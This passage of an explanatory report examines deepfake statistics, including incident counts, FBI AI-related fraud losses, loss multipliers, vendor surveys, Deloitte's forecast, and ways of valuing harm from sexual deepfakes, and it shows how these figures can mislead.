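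The type of source also changes the apparent mix of harms. Surfshark classed 31% of incidents as fraud, 23% as explicit content and 22% as political. Deeptrace's figure of 96% for pornography is compatible with Surfshark's 23%, because pornographic websites host many videos that newspapers would not report individually.

Counts from a single company can also conflict. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics*, a collection of figures by a security firm, cites 2,031 verified incidents recorded by the detection company Resemble AI in the third quarter of 2025. Spiralytics, a marketing agency, quotes Resemble AI's figures for the whole of 2025, in which 311 incidents involving sexual images made up 20% of the total. That implies about 1,550 incidents in the year, fewer than in the third quarter alone. The yearly figure refers to "unique" incidents, so Resemble AI may have merged duplicate reports,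 but a reader who combined the two counts would wrongly conclude that incidents had fallen sharply.

According to Spiralytics, 81% of the unique incidents had a single news outlet as their source. It also puts the incidents' combined audience at 296.4 billion, about 37 times the world's population. That total must come from adding overlapping audiences, so it doesn't measure how many people saw a deepfake.

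### Security firms' detections

Companies that check identities for banks see attacks that never reach the police or the press. Bright Defense quotes figures from two of these companies. Entrust says deepfakes make up 40% of biometric fraud, meaning attempts to defeat checks of a face or similar feature. Sumsub says they made up 7% of all fraud attempts in 2024, after detections rose fourfold in a year. Both figures could be true, since most fraud attempts don't involve a copied face.

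Interpreting a fourfold rise in detections requires knowing how many checks the company ran. If a firm doubles the number of banks it serves and its improved software catches twice the share of fakes, its detections quadruple even though each bank faces as many attacks as before. A rate per 100,000 checks would remove the effect of new customers, but not of better software.

The unit of counting is a problem here too. One fraudster whose program retries a failed check 1,000 times can add 1,000 attempts to the count, even if he is copying only one person's face. The count also leaves out the deepfakes that did the most harm, because the software passed them as genuine. These firms' data are useful for spotting new methods of attack, but they don't show how many people have had their identity stolen. The firms also have an interest in reporting large numbers.

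### From 500,000 deepfakes to eight million

The most repeated figure is that people shared 500,000 deepfakes in 2023 and eight million in 2025. Bright Defense credits the 500,000 to DeepMedia, another detection company, via Reuters. In the Reuters article, published in May 2023, DeepMedia estimated how many video and voice deepfakes people would share on social media that year, so the 500,000 was partly a forecast.

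The eight million began as a forecast too, and its wording hardened over a year.

| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | British government case study | "a projected eight million will be shared in 2025" |
| 5 February 2026 | British government announcement | "estimated to have been shared" |
| 19 February 2026 | British government case study | "around eight million deepfakes were shared" |

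The earliest of these pages, the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, gives no source for the projection. Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes ‘greatest challenge of the online age’* repeated it. A year later, the government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* dropped the word "projected", and two weeks later its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* stated the number as fact. None of the three government pages mentions a count of what people actually shared in 2025.

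Other writers then attributed the figure to different sources. Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) attributes it to "government figures". Colman, who runs a detection company, calls it the result of a "UK government study" in *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes* and says it looks small compared with his firm's own observations. Siwei Lyu, writing in Fortune (2025), credits it to another security firm, DeepStrike. Readers who find the number in all these places may think that several organisations have confirmed it, but these sources are probably repeating one estimate.

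The eight million figure seems to come from assuming that the number started at 500,000 and doubled every six months for two years, which multiplies it by exactly 16. This is a guess, because nobody has published the calculation, but a real count would be unlikely to give such a round multiple.

The growth rates reported with the figure don't match it either. A sixteenfold rise over two years is a total increase of 1,500%, or annual growth of 300%. Lyu's article gives annual growth of nearly 900%, which would have turned 500,000 into about 50 million. Spiralytics gives annual growth of nearly 1,500%, which would have produced about 128 million.

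It is also unclear what the eight million figure includes. DeepMedia's estimate covered video and voice, while the British government's definition also includes images. "Shared" could refer to the number of separate deepfakes or the number of times they were posted. If images are included, eight million is probably far too low for the whole internet over a year. The New York Times estimated that Grok's account on X alone posted about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, though some of the women may have been invented.

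## What deepfake harms cost, and why estimates differ

Suppose a firm sends £1 million to fraudsters after a call in its director's cloned voice, and its bank gets £400,000 back. A news report could fairly give more than one figure for the cost, such as the £1 million sent or the £600,000 not recovered.

| Kind of cost | What it covers | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Gross loss | Money sent to the fraudsters | £1 million |
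| Net loss | What remains lost after recovery | £600,000 |
| Added loss | The part that would not have happened without the deepfake | £240,000 of the net loss, if an ordinary caller would have succeeded six times in ten |
| Response | Lawyers, investigators and staff time afterwards | £80,000 |
| Prevention | Detection software, training and extra checks | £50,000 a year |
| Costs with no invoice | Distress, lost schooling, abandoned careers | The deceived employee leaves her profession |

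The first three overlap, so adding them together would count the same money more than once. Prevention spending can also rise while losses fall. A firm that starts ringing back to confirm every large payment spends more on staff and probably loses less to fraud, so higher spending doesn't by itself show that fraud is getting worse.

### The FBI's first count

The most detailed official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from people and companies. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints related to AI. The averages below are the losses it reports divided by the number of complaints.

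| 2025 complaints | Number | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| – investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |
| – everything else | 18,008 | $261 million | $14,500 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,700 |
| – investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.649 billion | $118,500 |
| – everything else | 935,613 | $12.228 billion | $13,100 |

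AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of the total but 4.3% of the losses, and their average loss was almost twice the overall average. The mix of crimes explains about two-thirds of that difference. Investment fraud, in which people may hand over their savings across several months, made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. If losses in each type of AI-related complaint had matched the usual amount for that type, the average AI-related loss would still have been about $33,600. AI may explain some of the remaining third, but so could a few very large losses.

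The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That includes complaints about calls in a cloned voice and about romance fraudsters who used a chatbot to write their messages. It would also include a complaint about a fake trading program advertised as "AI-powered", even if no AI was involved. The FBI doesn't say how many of the complaints involved a copied face or voice.

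This breadth helps explain why investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. Investment fraud is the costliest crime in the FBI's figures with or without AI. According to the FBI, criminals use AI in these schemes to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives endorse the investment. Only the videos are deepfakes, and the report doesn't give separate losses for the two methods.

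The label also misses cases, because a victim who was completely taken in has no reason to mention AI. The FBI points out that all investment fraud cost more than $8 billion and infers that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap between the $632 million labelled as involving AI and the $8.6 billion total isn't evidence for it. The gap would be the same if fraudsters who used no AI had taken 93% of the money.

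The categories closest to the best-known deepfake frauds are small. Companies made 135 AI-related complaints about business email compromise, with losses of $30.3 million, or 1% of all losses from that crime. Victims of "distress" calls, such as calls from someone posing as a grandson in jail, reported losing a little over $5 million. AI-related employment fraud cost nearly $13 million. The FBI discusses that figure alongside impostors who fake their voices in job interviews. But it defines employment fraud as a crime against people who think they have been hired, so jobseekers may have lost much of the money.

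All these figures are closest to gross losses. FBI analysts review complaints and remove duplicates where they can, but the agency doesn't mention in its data notes deducting money that victims later recovered. In 2025 its recovery team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and got banks to freeze $679 million, or 58%. Returning all the frozen money to victims would reduce the year's total losses by only about 3%, because the team handled so few of the million complaints. Banks may have refunded other victims without the FBI knowing.

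The FBI's figures can't show how much AI has added to fraud losses, because nobody knows what the same people would have lost to fraudsters without it. They also can't show growth, because the FBI did not use the AI label in earlier years. When it publishes a second count, some of any increase may come from victims who have learned to suspect AI.

### Scaling up for people who never complain

Most fraud victims never contact the FBI, so its total is too low. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026, updated in July) estimates that online scams and crimes in the United States cost $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure.

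The multiplier comes from a 2017 survey of 51,200 adults by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which 14% of fraud victims said they had reported the crime to the authorities. If 14% of losses are reported to the FBI, the full amount is the FBI's total divided by 0.14, which the group rounds to 7.1 times that total.

The 14% figure is a share of victims, not of money lost, as the Consumer Federation of America acknowledges. It also accepts that people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it. A made-up example shows how much this could matter.

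| | Small losses | Large losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Loss each | $500 | $50,000 | |
| Share who report | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| True losses | $45,000 | $500,000 | $545,000 |
| Reported losses | $4,500 | $250,000 | $254,500 |

Here 14% of victims report, the same share as in the survey, but multiplying the reported losses by 7.1 gives $1.8 million, more than three times the true figure. The correct multiplier would be about 2.1.

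Other surveys give different reporting rates. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 26% of adults who had lost money to an online scam had contacted law enforcement, which would put total losses for 2025 at about $80 billion. Pew's rate leaves out victims who lost nothing, which suits an estimate of total losses because those victims don't add to the total. The federation thinks the rate may be too high because of this omission.

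The multiplier may also be too low. Someone who tells the local police has reported the crime, but the FBI may never hear of it. In 2018 the head of IC3 estimated that only 10% to 12% of victims complained to the centre. At 10%, the 2025 total would be $209 billion. The federation describes its estimate as a floor, but it falls somewhere within a wide range of possible totals.

The federation also applies the multiplier to the FBI's AI-related losses, turning $893 million into $6.3 billion. This is much closer to a guess, because getting from the FBI's figure to the cost of deepfakes requires three unknown numbers:

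deepfake losses = $893 million × *a* ÷ (*b* × *c*)

*a* is the share of AI-related losses that involved a deepfake, *b* is the share of deepfake losses that victims report, and *c* is the share of reported deepfake losses where the complaint mentions AI. If *a* is 25%, *b* is 50% and *c* is 80%, the estimate is about $560 million. If they are 75%, 14% and 25%, it is about $19 billion. The 2017 survey is evidence only for *b*, and it took place in the year the word "deepfake" first appeared.

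The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), also wrongly describes AI fraud as having "added another $6.3 billion". The FBI gives each complaint one crime type and then adds labels such as "AI-related", so the $893 million is already part of the $20.877 billion, and the $6.3 billion part of the $148.2 billion.

### What company surveys measure

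Companies have reasons to keep fraud quiet, so a confidential survey could in principle find losses they never report to the FBI. The most alarming results come from Pindrop, which sells voice-detection tools and exposed the job applicant "Ivan X". According to *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026), Pindrop surveyed more than 250 US security leaders, and 74% said they had encountered a suspected deepfake attack in the past year. One in four of those reported losing over $1 million in a single incident.

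"Losing" is misleading here. Pindrop's press release, published in IT Business Net's *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026), refers to "$1 million or more in costs". Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* that these costs include repairs and staff time as well as direct losses. A company could therefore report $1 million in costs without having sent the fraudsters any money.

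These extra costs can be large. The Consumer Federation of America cites research in which each dollar that financial institutions lost directly to fraud led to more than five dollars of other costs. The research is by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-prevention services. At that rate, a direct loss of $83,000 would bring the total cost to about $500,000. The finding covers fraud in general, so it may not hold for deepfakes.

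Pindrop's percentages are also hard to reconcile with how these attacks usually go. When an employee hangs up on a suspicious caller, the company loses a few minutes. Yet nearly half of the companies that had encountered an attack, or only suspected one, put the cost of an incident at $500,000 or more. Perhaps Pindrop surveyed mostly very large companies. Some respondents may also have included the cost of later break-ins, since 49% of the affected companies reported follow-on cyberattacks such as ransomware. And some security chiefs may have only estimated their figures.

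If 250 people answered Pindrop's survey, about 46 reported costs of at least $1 million, for a total of at least $46 million. By comparison, all companies together reported $30.3 million to the FBI as AI-related business email compromise in 2025. The two figures cover different periods and different costs, and companies surely fail to report many frauds. Still, either underreporting is enormous or Pindrop's respondents counted their costs generously.

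An October 2025 survey by IRONSCALES, an email-security company, produced much lower figures. Among organisations that had lost money, 61% had lost more than $100,000 and 19% $500,000 or more. That group excludes companies that lost nothing, so its share of large losses should be higher than Pindrop's, but it is less than half as high. The most likely reason is that Pindrop's figure includes response costs, though the companies surveyed may also differ in size.

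*1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey in which 25% of respondents knew of an incident involving a deepfake, voice clone or AI impersonation, and 21% weren't sure whether anyone had targeted their organisation. The survey didn't measure cost. Tandem, which sells compliance software, received only 85 responses, so the 25% is about 21 people. Even if Tandem had chosen respondents at random, the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 34%.

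Pindrop's survey found 74% and Tandem's found 25% in the same month, but Pindrop counted suspicions, while Tandem let respondents say they were unsure. Tandem's sample also included credit unions, which may attract less attention from gangs than large companies do.

Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) falls between the two. Of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 43% reported at least one deepfake incident on an audio call and 37% on a video call. Gartner sells advice to these executives. Its figures count incidents, including those that cost nothing, so they can't be converted into an estimate of financial losses.

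Surveys of spending on prevention have a different weakness. In SAS's *Study*, 55% of respondents expected their organisations to increase their budgets for anti-fraud technology, which SAS sells, over the next two years. Even if they are right, the answer gives no amount, and most anti-fraud systems also guard against stolen cards and forged invoices. Estimating spending on deepfakes would therefore require deciding how much of a shared system's cost to attribute to them.

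All these sponsors gain if companies worry about fraud, which is a reason to check their methods but doesn't make their figures wrong. A more useful survey would pick companies at random, include those that lost nothing, and ask separately about the money sent, the money recovered and the cost of responding to the fraud.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Articles about deepfakes often repeat the $40 billion as if it were the expected cost of deepfakes.

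The FBI recorded losses of $12.5 billion from all internet crime in 2023, including ransomware and goods that never arrived. Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion is so close to this that it must cover nearly all reported online crime, not just crime involving AI. In 2025, the FBI recorded only $893 million in AI-related losses, which would have to grow about 45-fold by 2027 to reach the projected $40 billion.

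Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32% a year. Four years of growth at that rate would turn $12.3 billion into $37.3 billion. Reaching $40 billion would take slightly more than 34% a year. Rounding up the final figure could explain this small discrepancy.

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023, an average of 44% a year. Deloitte's forecast therefore assumes that fraud will grow more slowly than it did in those years. Most of the earlier rise came before chatbots and voice-cloning services were in wide use, so an analyst could have made the same forecast by extending the trend in the FBI's figures, without considering generative AI.

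Deloitte's forecast has been fairly accurate so far. At 32% growth a year, losses would have reached $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. This shows that Deloitte predicted total online crime losses well, not that AI caused the increase. Even if AI did, deepfakes might account for only part of it, because generative AI also helps fraudsters write emails and build fake websites. To estimate the losses added by AI, Deloitte would have needed to forecast losses without AI and subtract them from its $40 billion total, which it didn't do.

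### A few very large losses

Fraud losses vary so widely that a single case can substantially change totals and averages. The 135 companies that complained to the FBI about AI-related business email compromise lost an average of about $224,000. If one more company had lost $25.6 million, as Arup did, the category's total would have risen by 85% and the average would have risen to about $411,000.

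One or two very large claims may explain the FBI's loss figures for AI-related copyright and counterfeiting complaints. People made only 63 of these complaints, under 3% of all complaints about those crimes, but they accounted for $10.1 million, or 38% of the category's losses. The FBI doesn't publish the individual amounts that would confirm this explanation.

Large losses cause even more trouble in surveys. Suppose one company in 1,000 loses $25 million to a deepfake each year and the rest lose nothing. The true average is $25,000 per company. A survey of 250 companies has a 78% chance of including none of the affected companies, and its average would then be zero. If it includes one, its average would be $100,000, four times the true figure. A survey of that size can't produce the right average even if every company answers honestly.

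Scaling the result up to a whole country makes the error larger. If the country has 100,000 similar companies, the true annual loss is $2.5 billion, but the estimate from the survey would be either zero or at least $10 billion. The higher estimate would also be much more likely to be reported in the news.

The average loss also depends on which complaints are counted. For 2024, the Consumer Federation of America gives the average loss per FBI complaint as $19,312 across all complaints and $64,782 across the 30% that involved a financial loss. Both are correct, but the first is useful for estimating total losses from the number of complaints, and the second for describing how much victims lose when money is taken.

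Neither average describes a typical victim, because a small number of people who lost their life savings pull both up. The median, the amount that half of victims lost less than, would be a better guide because one company's $25 million loss hardly changes it. But multiplying the median by the number of victims doesn't give the total loss, which matters to an insurer or a government. A good report would give both the median and the total, along with the total excluding the few largest cases.

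Large cases also distort comparisons over time. If a country has one Arup-sized fraud this year and none the next, its recorded losses may fall sharply even if many more small firms pay fraudsters. The alleged New York scheme could make one year look exceptionally bad if a database recorded its $129 million under the year of the indictment, although at least one of the gang's alleged attempts took place in 2024.

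### Putting a price on sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes account for very little of the money victims send to criminals, so financial losses are a poor guide to which victims need help. The FBI report includes 214 AI-related complaints about the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, with reported losses totaling $9,866, or about $46 each. People aged 60 or over lost an average of about $112,000 per AI-related complaint.

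Sextortion shows the same pattern, whether the images are real or fake. In 2025, complainants under 20 reported losing about $115 each, and those aged 60 or over about $2,400. Teenagers have less money to hand over. The case of the 16-year-old in Kentucky who died after blackmailers demanded $3,000 could be recorded as a loss of zero.

Some of the costs are recorded in bills. One of the women in the Sydney case and her partner spent more than A$20,000 gathering evidence. Other victims pay for therapy, lawyers or a move to another town. Adding up these bills would give a minimum cost, but it would make a victim who can afford a lawyer appear more badly harmed than one who can't.

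Economists have a way to put a price on distress. They measure health in *quality-adjusted life years*, where 1 is a year in full health and a year of illness counts for less. British Treasury guidance values one such year at about £70,000. The cost of an injury to a group of people is then:

cost = victims × share who become ill × loss of quality × years of illness × £70,000

Suppose there are 1,000 victims of sexual deepfakes, a fifth become depressed for a year, and depression reduces their quality of life by 0.2. The cost is £2.8 million, or £2,800 per victim. If half are depressed for three years instead, the cost is £21 million, or £21,000 per victim. Choosing between these estimates requires knowing how many victims become ill and for how long. The ten-country survey of image-based abuse doesn't provide this, because it didn't report deepfake victims' mental health separately or measure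 how long the harm lasted.

Lost schooling and abandoned careers are easier to value in money, at least in principle. Economists often estimate that an extra year of education raises a person's earnings by about a tenth. A girl who leaves school a year early because of a deepfake, and would otherwise have earned £30,000 a year, might lose about £3,000 a year, or £120,000 over a 40-year career before adjusting for inflation or interest. But a researcher would have to establish that she left because of the deepfake. The method also values the harm at less if she would have gone into badly paid work, and at nothing if she stays at school but is miserable there.

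Both methods also give a price of zero to a deepfake that its subject never discovers, even if making it wronged her.

A 2022 US law lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images and claim a fixed $150,000 instead of proving their actual losses. The DEFIANCE bill would offer the same amount for sexual deepfakes, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Fixed sums mean victims don't have to put a figure on their distress in court, and they may deter some people from making deepfakes. Congress didn't calculate these sums from evidence about what victims suffer, so multiplying $150,000 by the number of victims would not give the cost of sexual deepfakes to society.
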